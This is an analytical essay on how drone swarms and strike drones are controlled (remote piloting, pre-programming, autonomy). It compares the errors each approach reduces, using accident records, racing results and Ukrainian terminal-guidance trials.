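# Remote Control, Pre-programming and Autonomy in Drone Swarms: Which Errors Each Reduces

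## How drone swarms are controlled and how they go wrong

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person on the ground usually steers a single drone by radio, watching either the aircraft or the picture from its camera. Armies, rescue services, surveyors and entertainment companies now also fly drones in groups, some with more than a thousand aircraft. One person cannot steer that many by hand, so software has to do part of the work, either before take-off or during the flight.

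In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with each other. Many groups that look like swarms do not qualify. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of the 1,218 drones that Intel flew for the 2018 Winter Olympics. If each drone only follows its own flight path and has no data on its neighbours, the display is not a swarm, though a spectator cannot tell this without knowing the software.

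The common claim that combining AI with remote control reduces errors is too vague to test easily. "Error" can mean a crash, a lost signal, a wrong target or a bad file, and a measure that prevents one of these may have no effect on the others.

### Four ways to run a group

In the simplest form of remote control, each drone has its own pilot, who steers it over a link while it flies. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, cites US civil rules under which one person may not fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also gives at least one operator per aircraft as the US military baseline. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts three to six people in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees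 through its camera. They include the pilot, someone watching sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike.

Remote control depends on the link between operator and drone. CSIS notes that when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, most such drones fall out of the sky or drift off course. Remote control also scales badly, because it is limited by fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage before performance falls. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen argue in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (2021) that piloting every unit cancels many of the advantages of having a swarm.

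Pre-programmed drones follow a plan that people load before launch. No pilot steers them, and they do not choose between goals. A hundred drones can fly a hundred different paths this way without exchanging data, but someone has to get the whole plan right beforehand.

With neighbour rules, a swarm can fly without a separate pilot or planned path for each drone. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) describes the classic rules, which go back to Reynolds: each drone moves away from anything too close, matches the velocity of nearby drones, and stays with the flock. Each drone applies these rules using its own sensors and computer, and nobody plans the flock's shape.

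Simple rules can cause problems that no one intended, even when every drone works correctly. Saffre and colleagues describe two drones that hover 100 metres apart and are instructed to keep 50 metres between them. Each accelerates towards the other at 10 metres per second squared, up to a speed of 10 metres per second. They reach the right distance at full speed, need another second to stop, and end up 40 metres apart. They then back away, overshoot again, and keep swinging between 40 and 60 metres. Halving the acceleration makes the problem worse, because each drone takes twice as long to stop and the gap swings between 30 and 70 metres.

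The settings matter even more with more drones. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten small quadcopters outdoors, each reacting only to its two most influential neighbours. One setting controlled how strongly a drone turned to match its neighbours' heading, and another controlled how strongly it turned towards them. The researchers held the attraction at 0.5 and varied the matching strength from 0.025 to 0.4. The drones milled about in a loose cluster at low values and flew together in one direction at high values. The change came in a narrow range, between about 0.1 and 0.2, where the group's behaviour fluctuated most.

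In simulation, Verdoucq and colleagues had found the unstable band lower, at 0.05 to 0.075. An engineer who relied on that result and chose 0.1 would have expected orderly flight but got a group close to disorder. Doubling the simulated group from ten to twenty drones roughly doubled the matching strength needed for orderly flight, so a setting that works for one size of swarm may fail for another. The field data were limited, and one setting did not fit the trend. Verdoucq and colleagues see a use for the unstable band, since a group close to it responds more readily to an intruder.

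Finally, software can assign tasks and select actions while the drones are in the air. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, sorts the designs by how centralised they are. In the most centralised, one planner collects data from all the drones and tasks each one. In between, squad leaders do the same for smaller groups, or the drones divide tasks by electronic vote or auction. In the least centralised, the drones only react to one another, as they do under flocking rules. A central planner can reach a good solution quickly, but it needs bandwidth and gives an enemy a single target. A swarm without one withstands losses and jamming better, but its operators find it harder to predict what it will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked similar designs on five attributes, including predictability, resilience and speed, and found that none was best on all five. Their rankings are relative judgements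 based on research and interviews, not flight tests.

This kind of control changes what people have to specify. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 micro-drones, planners wanted a flight plan for each one, but none existed because the drones determined their own paths in flight. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to learn to ask for a box of airspace instead.

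These control arrangements can be freely combined. For short manoeuvres, Saffre and colleagues favour having one pilot steer a lead drone while the others keep formation around it. This is an example of shared control, in which a person and a machine divide a task or hand it back and forth. For patrols lasting hours or days, they favour having the operator mark an area on a map and leave the routes and recharging to the software.

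### Pre-programmed and autonomous

People often call a drone that flies itself "autonomous", whether it follows a script or chooses its own actions. *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a notice from the European aviation regulator EASA, distinguishes the two. An automatic drone flies a route that its operator defined before take-off, and a remote pilot has to take over when something happens that the program does not cover. An autonomous drone handles unforeseen events without a pilot. EASA allows automatic drones in all its categories of flight but bars autonomous ones from the "open" category, because that category's rules do not provide for the verification they need.

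A drone is autonomous to the extent that it chooses its own actions in flight based on what it senses, within limits that people set. Requiring it to cope with everything unforeseen would set a very high bar, so this weaker definition is more useful for comparing real systems.

If builders put up a crane overnight on a delivery route, a pre-programmed drone with no obstacle sensor will fly into it, and so will every later drone on the same route. An autonomous drone may detect the crane and go round it, but it may also mistake a shadow for a crane and turn back with the parcel. The pre-programmed drone crashes because it correctly follows an out-of-date plan, which someone can prevent by checking the route that morning. The autonomous drone has a sound plan but turns back because its software misreads the scene. Preventing that error requires testing the software on a great many scenes, and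 the drone may still encounter one that the tests didn't cover.

Some designs combine pre-programming with autonomy. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe drones that carry a library of behaviours people wrote in advance, such as searching and tracking, and can switch between them in flight according to what they sense. These drones are autonomous only in choosing which behaviour to use. They are more predictable than drones that work out their own response to a general command, but they do badly when a situation calls for a behaviour that nobody wrote.

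### Where the human is in the loop

Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, sets out the usual terms for the human's role. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene. Scharre argues that these labels mean little unless one specifies the task. A toaster and a land mine both run with the human out of the loop once someone has set them, but the land mine is far more dangerous. An "autonomous car" drives itself, but a person still chooses the destination.

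In a mission to find and strike a vehicle, the degree of human control may vary from step to step. The drones may navigate without help, and during the search, software may flag vehicles while an operator watches. The operator may then have to approve the target. After that, the swarm may select which drone attacks, based on distance and payload, in a division of labour that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe. Most steps in such a mission are autonomous, but the choice of target has a human in the loop. Jamming the operator's link during navigation therefore does little harm, whereas jamming it when the operator has to approve the target should stop the mission.

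Regulators have arrived at the same approach. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), from the US civil aviation authority, starts from the principle that designers automate tasks, not aircraft. It sorts automation into four categories:

- Assistive automation helps the pilot with a task but cannot perform it.
- Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
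- Alternative automation needs no supervision while it runs, but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task in the rest.
- Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of doing the task at all.

*JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023), written for an international group of regulators, likewise assesses drones function by function. Even the US military defines an autonomous weapon by how it selects and engages targets, not by how it flies (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

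Older accounts rated whole systems on a scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels in 1978, from fully manual to fully automatic. Many rival scales followed, but they rarely agreed, and Scharre reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, abandoned levels.

A scale of automation levels is still useful within a single task. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) analysed results from 41 people who each worked with four simulated drones on a reconnaissance mission, classifying targets as friendly, enemy or neither. In the manual condition, the person classified the targets. In the advice condition, the software suggested an answer, and in the consent condition, it filled one in for the person to confirm or change. The fourth condition was veto, which usually means that the software's decision stands unless the person objects. The software detected the targets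 even in the manual condition, so "manual" referred only to classification.

Studies disagree about which level of autonomy works best. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a 2002 experiment in which performance improved most when the software asked for consent, while Saffre and colleagues cite work in which operators did better with a veto.

A human on the loop also needs to be able to intervene. Defense One (2015) points out that a software "kill switch" for a malfunctioning weapon works only while the communications link is up and the system still responds to commands. An operator who can see the fault but cannot control the machine is out of the loop for that step.

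### Types of error

A link failure occurs when the connection between drone and operator drops out, is jammed or becomes too slow to be useful. An execution error occurs when the task is right but is performed badly, as when a driver picks a good parking space and scrapes the pillar. A set-up error happens before launch, when someone loads the wrong plan, data or limits, and it can occur even if the drone itself works properly. For example, someone might mistype a corner of the drone's geofence, the software boundary that it is not supposed to cross.

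A judgement error means choosing the wrong target, or acting when no action is right. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase off the baggage belt makes this error, even if they lift it smoothly. A supervision error occurs when the person monitoring the drones misses a fault, reacts too late or overrides a machine that was right. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

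A shared error is a single fault that appears in every drone in the group at once, just as a wrong address printed on an invitation sends every guest to the wrong house. The term refers to how far a fault spreads, not where it came from, so a set-up error or a judgement error can also be shared.

A low rate of one type of error is not evidence about the rate of another, because each is counted differently. Execution errors are counted per flight or per landing, and judgement errors per decision. Supervision errors can occur only when there is something to supervise, and their rate depends on how often a person who could have caught a fault failed to do so. If a drone hits what it aims at 98 times in 100 (an invented figure), that figure covers only attacks on targets someone had already chosen. It does not show how often the choice was right, and good aim makes the result of a wrong choice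 worse.

Safety engineers separate the types for the same reason. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) lists a swarm's hazards by function. Loss of navigation can cause a crash, while a missed target makes a search less effective. The design handles a lost link separately, by forcing the drone to return to base before it can go out of control.

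Reducing one type of error can also increase another. The FAA credits automation with reducing losses of control, mid-air collisions and flights into terrain, but also lists problems with it, including over-reliance, confusing modes and pilots who lack practice when the automation is unavailable. Automation may reduce the workload in normal flight but add to it during a failure, when supervision matters most.

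### Independent and shared failures

Having many drones protects a swarm against some errors but not others. For example, if 100 drones fly a mission and each has a 0.05 probability of failing, independently of the rest, an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5 will fail. About 99 missions out of 100 will have ten or fewer failures. The chance that all 100 drones fail is 0.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>130</sup>.

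Now suppose the drones themselves are flawless, but all 100 load the same mission file, which has a 0.01 probability of containing a mistake that brings every drone down. The average loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 drone per mission, so by that measure the second fleet is five times as safe as the first. But on average, it loses no drones in 99 missions out of 100 and all of them in the remaining one.

| | Independent failures, 0.05 per drone | One shared file, 0.01 per mission |
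|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 5 drones | 1 drone |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | about 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | about 1 in 10<sup>130</sup> | 1 in 100 |

The second fleet is better for an owner who cares only about replacement costs. It is far worse for a mission that needs 80 working drones, because it fails once in a hundred attempts, while the first fleet almost never fails. Twenty spare drones nearly eliminate the risk from independent failures, but no number of spares helps against the bad file, because the spares load it too.

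Real groups lie between these extremes. *Failure-Sentient Composition For Swarm-Based Drone Services* (2023) observes that drones delivering parcels as a unit are not independent, since a faulty one affects the healthy ones around it. In *Computing on the Fly*, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 47 experts on civilian drones and warn of failures that nobody can predict by studying one vehicle. Coordination software that works in simulation may oscillate or deadlock with real aircraft.

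A fault can also affect the whole group without any bad file. According to Small Wars Journal, a failure in military AI would recur in every node that runs the same model. Even a hundred separate pilots can lose their drones together if one jammer covers the frequencies they use.

Variety helps protect a swarm from failures that affect every vehicle at once. Identical aircraft, for example, can all run short of energy at the same time. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) argues that such a shortage would end the mission for a fleet of identical aircraft, but becomes a manageable supply problem when the group includes surface vehicles that can support them. Variety also makes backup systems more reliable. If two navigation channels each fail once in a hundred flights, they fail together once in ten thousand if they are independent, and far more often if both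 rely on the same satellite signal.

Shared faults are also hard to find in a safety record. If the imaginary fleet with the shared file flies 100 missions, it logs 10,000 drone flights but only 100 trials of the file. The chance that a mistake in the file causes no failure in any of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. The operators would need roughly 300 clean missions in a row before that chance fell to 5 per cent.

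## Landing and racing by remote pilots and by software

Hand flying and automatic flight are easiest to compare when one aircraft does one task without having to coordinate with others. Usable records exist for two such tasks, landing large military drones and racing small ones through gates. Most failures in both are execution errors, which are easy to notice.

### Two ways to land

Remote pilots landed the US Air Force's MQ-1 Predator, a surveillance and strike drone that first flew in 1994. They used a joystick and rudder pedals at a ground station, and their forward camera covered only 30 degrees, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the FAA. In Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), the general whose wing landed Predators at Kandahar compared the view to looking through a soda straw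 and said the aircraft was very light by the end of a mission and hard to control in a crosswind.

Route Fifty describes software that lands the Army's small Shadow drone and its MQ-1C, a relative of the Predator that was called the Sky Warrior at the time and is now the Gray Eagle. A radar on the ground tracks a transponder on the aircraft. The software compares the aircraft's position with the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway, and sends speed, pitch and roll commands to keep it close to that line. If a gust pushes the aircraft too far off, the software breaks off the landing, brings the aircraft round and tries again. The Air Force's much larger Global Hawk is pre-programmed from take-off to landing, and its crew mainly monitors it.

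In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing weapons buyer, criticised the Air Force for not adding automatic landing to the Predator. Defense Daily quotes him as saying that a third of the Predators had been lost, and that automatic landing could probably have prevented a sixth of those losses. *Young Slams AF Over UAVs* (2009) gives his spokesman's figures of 195 aircraft bought since 1994 and 65 lost in Class A mishaps, the most serious category. The spokesman attributed 36 per cent of the losses to human error, often linked to problems with the ground station, and said about 15 per cent happened during landing. That is about ten aircraft, so a faultless landing system would still have left about 55 losses.

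The fleets differed in more than how they landed. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in reply to Young that the Air Force was keeping 35 Predator and Reaper patrols in the air at once over Iraq and Afghanistan, while the Army's version was not yet ready. Each Predator had one crew that took off and landed by local radio and another that flew the mission by satellite from Nevada. Handing an aircraft from one ground station to another is risky. Williams describes a Predator crew that did the checklist steps out of order during such a handover, switched off the engine and the stability system, and lost the aircraft.

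### What the accident records show

The Army's Hunter, which pilots land by hand, and its Shadow, which lands automatically, allow a closer comparison. Williams took the accident records for both drones from the same database, which covered March 1989 to April 2004. He also reviewed Navy Pioneer accidents from 1986 to 2002 and the most serious Air Force accidents from December 1999 to December 2003.

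| Aircraft | How it landed | Accidents | Involving human factors | Pilot landing errors | Landing-system failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | Pilot beside the runway | 32 | 15 (47%) | 7 | None possible |
| Shadow | Software | 24 | 5 (21%) | 0 | 6 |
| Pioneer | Pilot beside the runway or ship's net | 239 | 68 (28%) | 46 | None possible |
| Predator | Pilot in a ground station | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 | None possible |

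Automatic landing eliminated Shadow accidents caused by pilot landing errors, but failures of the landing system caused others. Pilot landing errors made up 22 per cent of Hunter accidents, and landing-system failures made up 25 per cent of Shadow accidents. These are shares of accidents, not rates per landing, so they do not show which aircraft landed more safely. The two aircraft are also hard to compare because the Hunter weighed about five times as much as the Shadow.

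Hunter and Pioneer pilots stood outside and watched the aircraft, as hobbyists do with model planes, so left and right were reversed when it flew towards them to land. Predator pilots did not have this problem. Only one of the 12 Predator accidents involved a landing error, and most of those involving human factors were linked to mistakes in procedure.

The share of accidents attributed to humans also depends on how analysts count. Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues (2007), in *Birds of Prey*, note that a 2003 Pentagon study blamed human error for 16 per cent of Predator failures, while Williams found human factors in 67 per cent of accidents. Williams allowed an accident to have several causes and counted a poor display as a human factor. Aviation Today (2005) reports that an Air Force study found human factors in 60.2 per cent of mishaps across all the services from 1994 to 2003.

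Nullmeyer and colleagues examined all 30 Class A Predator mishaps from fiscal years 1997 to 2006, and they had the flying hours needed to calculate rates. Annual flying hours grew from under 3,000 to almost 60,000 over that period, while the rate fell from 23 mishaps per 100,000 hours in 1997–2003 to under 11 in 2004–2006. Pilots were still landing the aircraft by hand, so a study comparing the Predator before and after automatic landing could easily have credited the software with an improvement that came from a maturing aircraft.

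Over the same period, the share of mishaps that investigators blamed mainly on operators rose from 6 of the first 15 to 12 of the last 15. The rates suggest that this share rose because equipment failures became much rarer, not because operators flew worse. Operator error caused about 23 × 6/15 ≈ 9 mishaps per 100,000 hours in the earlier period and about 11 × 12/15 ≈ 9 in the later one.

More than two-thirds of the 30 mishaps began en route, where Predators spent most of their time. The landing mishaps all happened in the last three years and generally involved bounced landings that broke the landing gear and the camera. Some pilots had continued a poor approach when they should have gone around. The Army's software uses a fixed rule to make that decision.

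The best-known figure for the Gray Eagle comes from its manufacturer, General Atomics. Rees (2013), in *GA-ASI Gray Eagle UAS Completes 20,000 Automated Takeoffs and Landings*, reports the company's statement that the last 10,000 take-offs and landings caused no significant damage. If these were 10,000 independent landings, the true rate of damaging accidents was probably below 3 in 10,000. If the company counted take-offs and landings separately, only about half were landings, and the limit is about 6 in 10,000 landings. Either would be a strong record, but the Predator studies count flying hours rather than landings, so they give no comparable figure.

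### How delay makes a pilot over-correct

Nullmeyer and colleagues list control delay, the narrow view and the software interface among the threats to crews landing a Predator. Investigators often discussed pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. Nullmeyer and colleagues do not report how long the delay was or how many accidents it caused.

Flying by satellite makes the delay longer. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to a geostationary satellite and back down, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. The picture makes that trip to reach the pilot and the command makes it to reach the aircraft, so the two together take about half a second. Processing and relays can push the total past a second. The Predator's local landing crews avoided the satellite trip.

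To see why a one-second delay matters, suppose an aircraft is 2 metres above its glide path and the pilot's picture is one second old. The pilot corrects at 2 metres per second for every metre of error in the picture.

1. The picture shows the aircraft 2 metres too high, so the pilot brings it down towards the path at 4 metres per second.
2. After half a second, the aircraft is on the path. The picture still shows it 2 metres high, so the pilot keeps correcting.
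3. After one second, it is 2 metres too low, and the picture is only beginning to show the descent.
4. After 1.5 seconds, the picture finally shows it on the path and the pilot stops correcting. By then, the aircraft is 3 metres too low.
5. The pilot sees it sink below the path, corrects upwards and overshoots again, this time to about 4 metres too high.

If *x* is the height error, *k* the strength of the correction and *τ* the delay, this pilot follows the rule d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *τ*). The swings grow if *kτ* is above π/2, or about 1.57, and die away if it is below. Here *kτ* is 2, so they grow. If the pilot corrects half as strongly, *kτ* falls to 1, and the aircraft sinks 1 metre below the path, rises about half a metre above it and then settles. A pilot with a slow link therefore has to correct gently, but gentle corrections take longer to counter a gust, and there is little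 time close to the runway. A real aircraft also takes time to respond to its controls, which makes the problem worse.

Automatic landing avoids the problem because the distant pilot no longer steers, so the delay doesn't affect each small correction. The Air Force adopted it for the MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*, tests that ended in October 2020 included heavy crosswinds and landings with the link lost. Crews have since learned to land Reapers over a satellite link, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports. A human crew is still required for safety.

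### Errors that remain with automatic landing

Automatic landing depends on correct data. Williams describes a Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, that was hovering at 500 feet in November 2000 while its altimeter read 2 feet. People had damaged its antennas on the ground. When the crew commanded it to land, the helicopter, working as designed, descended 2 feet, registered a landing and shut down its engine.

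In another case, a failure of the automatic landing system damaged a Shadow. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the aircraft's antenna was broken, so the command stayed in the ground station's queue. When the crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land, the queued command went to that aircraft, and it crashed too.

With pre-programming, the error can happen long before the flight. Planners needed three to five weeks to write and check a Global Hawk mission. On one mission, a bug in the planning software set a taxi speed of 155 knots, and nobody noticed. After the aircraft landed at an alternate airfield, the crew told it to taxi. It accelerated, failed to make a turn and ran off the runway. This was a clear set-up error, but Williams had only three Global Hawk accident reports, too few for a meaningful percentage.

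*Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article from the Army's safety centre, attributes an average of 41 per cent of the Gray Eagle's mishaps over five years to human error. That is close to the Predator's 36 per cent, although Koch includes less serious mishaps. In one of his examples from Army drones, a crew did not load terrain data and the aircraft flew into the ground. In another, a crew entered the lost-link settings incorrectly and pointed an antenna the wrong way, and the aircraft ran out of fuel.

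### Racing against champions

Drone racing is a harder test of flying skill. Human racers wear video goggles and steer FPV drones through a series of gates. In 2022, Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races (Kaufmann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swift won several heats and set the fastest time, with peak speeds of about 22 metres per second. Swift had a stereo camera, and its developers used a motion-capture system to train the part of the software that corrected its position estimates.

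Bahnam and colleagues at TU Delft in the Netherlands took their own autonomous drone to a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. It had one camera and a motion sensor, and the organisers banned external positioning. The course was two laps of 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. In the knockout rounds against human pilots, the drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent recorded a time. It also won the final, for which the results list no times. The fastest human time listed was 19.14 seconds. Two other teams' autonomous drones lost to human pilots without recording a time.

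The TU Delft drone had a good deal of information about the course in advance. Bahnam and colleagues describe a map of the gates that its software used throughout, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says that the drone had no preloaded map. The software found the corners of a gate in the camera image and compared them with the gate's known size and position to calculate the drone's position. A small neural network, trained in simulation for this track, then set the motor commands 500 times a second.

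The drone was less reliable when it flew faster. The team's most dependable controller, which took about 23 seconds to complete the course, succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 43 flights. A faster one, which took about 17 seconds, succeeded in five of seven. It crashed in the other two because hard manoeuvres and vibration exceeded the motion sensor's range, so the drone lost track of its position. The team then had the software replace impossible readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded. Three flights are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but the fix directly addressed a clear cause.

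The Korean pilot MinChan Kim won a January 2026 rematch against the autonomous drone of TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi research team, by five races to four, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers. The drone had set the fastest autonomous lap of the event, at 12.032 seconds, but in the deciding race it hit a gate and could not recover. Kim knew the course by heart, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره*. A TII researcher told the newspaper that Kim could recover after a crash and the drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another aircraft could also disrupt its flight. An earlier paper from the same institute, *On Your Own* (2025), also reports a human win, by 5.04 seconds to 5.60.

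Drones that flew well alone did not fly well alongside others. In the four-drone race in April 2025, the TU Delft drone caught up with slower rivals, which it could not detect, and flew into one. Khaleej Times describes a four-drone race at the 2026 event in which two drones hit gates almost at once, a third spiralled off course and only one finished.

### Why good flying says little about choosing a target

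In landing and racing, people choose the goal before the flight. The aircraft must land on a particular runway, or the drone must pass the gates in a set order. The TU Delft drone had to recognise each gate, but it did not have to decide whether to fly through it.

The racing drone also had a map of the course. Its software rejected apparent gate corners that did not fit the map, so the drone could complete the course with half its camera images corrupted. A drone searching for enemy vehicles has no map of where they should be, and the vehicles' crews have good reason to hide them.

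Racing also gives fast, clear feedback. A drone that clips a gate crashes immediately, so the TU Delft team could give each crash a fixed penalty and run millions of attempts in simulation. After a strike on the wrong truck, the people responsible may find out weeks later or never, and they may disagree about whether it was wrong. Such late or disputed feedback makes it much harder to train software to choose targets well, or to measure how often it does. Strikes are also irreversible, while an aircraft that makes a bad approach to a runway can try again.

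The Fire Scout crash is the closest of these cases to a judgement error, because the helicopter's action would have been right if its altimeter reading had been true. A second altimeter could have exposed the false reading, but no instrument can measure whether a person is a combatant.

The landing and racing records are more relevant when a person has chosen the target and software only steers towards it, as in terminal guidance. The goal is then fixed and a miss is usually obvious, although the target may move and the drone has no map of its surroundings.

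## Ukrainian strike drones that combine a pilot with automatic guidance

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, usually one that a person has marked. Ukraine began buying drones with this software in 2024, largely because Russian jammers were cutting the radio link between pilots and their FPV drones. Ukraine's experience is the main field test of the claim that combining AI with remote control reduces errors. The test is imperfect because most reported hit rates come from interviews, and the one large trial reported no results for pilots flying by hand.

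### Why hand-flown drones miss

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) provides a rare logged record of hand-flown strikes. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. He counted a sortie as successful only if the drone reached its intended target, the crew had identified that target correctly and the explosive charge went off. By that standard, 43 per cent succeeded.

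Enemy jamming ended 31 per cent of the sorties. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about ended another 3 per cent, and interference from other drones on the same frequency ended at least 3 per cent. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit the target but the charge did not explode. Flat batteries, collisions with trees and power lines, misses and other problems accounted for roughly 10 per cent. The first three causes were all link failures, and together they caused about two-thirds of this team's failures (37 of 57 percentage points).

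These figures put a rough ceiling on what protection against jamming could have achieved. If the sorties that ended in jamming or interference had otherwise gone as well as the rest, the success rate would have been 43/63, or about 68 per cent. That is about 1.6 times the original rate, a large gain but well short of the three- or fourfold rise that people often quote for AI guidance. Terminal guidance alone would have gained less, because a drone that loses its link halfway to the target has nothing to lock on to yet.

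The log comes from one team in one sector, and most of its sorties were second strikes on targets that another weapon had already hit. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical faults or known interference are counted as failures. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off, which guidance software would not fix.

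### How the pilot and the software divide an attack

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes how the pilot and the software usually divide the work. The pilot flies the drone out by video, searches for a target, confirms it and switches on the target lock. The software then follows the target in the camera picture and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot drops. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small corrections. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that the automatic part covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

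The pilot is therefore in the loop when the target is chosen. After the lock, the pilot is on the loop while the link holds and out of the loop once it fails. If a civilian car pulls up beside the target after the link fails, nobody can call off the strike.

The distance at which the software can lock on matters because a jammer can cut the pilot's link once the drone is within range. CSIS describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from farther away no longer needs the link when it enters that area. Larger jammers cover much wider areas and may cut the link before the pilot has found a target, so terminal guidance helps less against them.

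Automatic guidance can also help when nobody is jamming, because hills and buildings block the radio signal as a drone descends. Jajcay describes pilots who climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that inertia would carry it there after they lost control. Software can keep correcting the drone's course after the pilot loses control.

Delay is another problem, as it was for Predator crews, and the target may be moving. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds for FPV pilots, and a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres in that time. Software on the drone avoids the radio delay because it uses images directly from the camera.

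The software was less precise than a good pilot can be. Operators told CSIS they expected it to hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning it would probably hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily at the weakest point. Comparing hit rates as if all hits were equal therefore somewhat overstates the software's performance relative to pilots.

Interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air, divide control between operator and software in a similar way. *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* (Chomsky, 2026) describes a system in which the operator selects a target and gives the command to engage, and the software then guides the drone.

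### What the Brave1 trial can prove

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, tested guidance systems from seven companies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* states that each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

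The test used a common scenario with a fixed pass mark, which gave buyers a better basis for judgement than the conflicting claims they had before. By March 2025, manufacturers had told CSIS that one widely used system could hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. Yet Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, from September 2025, still described AI drones as unable to hit moving trucks.

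Three attempts is a small sample, though. If a system hits with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, it scores exactly two hits with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and three hits with probability *p*³. Its chance of passing is the sum, 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Stopping after two hits or two misses does not change this probability, because a remaining attempt could not change the outcome.

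| True hit rate | Chance that one system passes | Chance that at least six of seven equally good systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 1 in 120,000 |
| 40% | 35% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Passes in six of the seven results would be almost impossible if all the systems hit only 20 per cent of the time under these conditions, and unlikely if they hit half the time. But the results cannot distinguish a typical hit rate of 70 per cent from one of 90 per cent. They also show little about any single product, since one that hits half the time has an even chance of being recommended. With 50 attempts and a pass mark of 30 hits, that product would have about a 10 per cent chance of passing, while one with a true hit rate of 70 per cent would have about a 95 per cent chance.

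The ministry did not publish the number of hits, but the rules limit the possible total. The six passing teams scored at least 12 hits between them. If all seven teams used all three attempts, the total was 12 to 19 hits in 21 flights, or 57 to 90 per cent.

The ministry also did not report how well pilots would have done on the same course by hand, but Jajcay's log allows a rough estimate. His team hit 68 per cent of the time when jamming and interference are left out, and a pilot with that hit rate would pass this test about 76 per cent of the time. The true pass rate may well be lower, because most of his team's targets had already been hit once and were probably easier to hit than a moving vehicle. Even so, a pass is weak evidence that the software flies better than a pilot with a clear link.

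The official account also does not mention jamming, which guidance is mainly meant to overcome. The hands-off rule partly makes up for this, because a drone that hits without pilot input should also hit when a jammer blocks that input, provided it has already locked on. But the trial does not establish how often drones at the front get close enough to lock on.

It is also unclear whether the drone or a human chose the target. LB.ua, relaying Brave1's account, wrote that the drone had to acquire the vehicle by itself, while the ministry stressed that a human still decides on a strike. The published descriptions mention one vehicle and no decoys or civilian traffic, so a system could pass without having to tell a right target from a wrong one.

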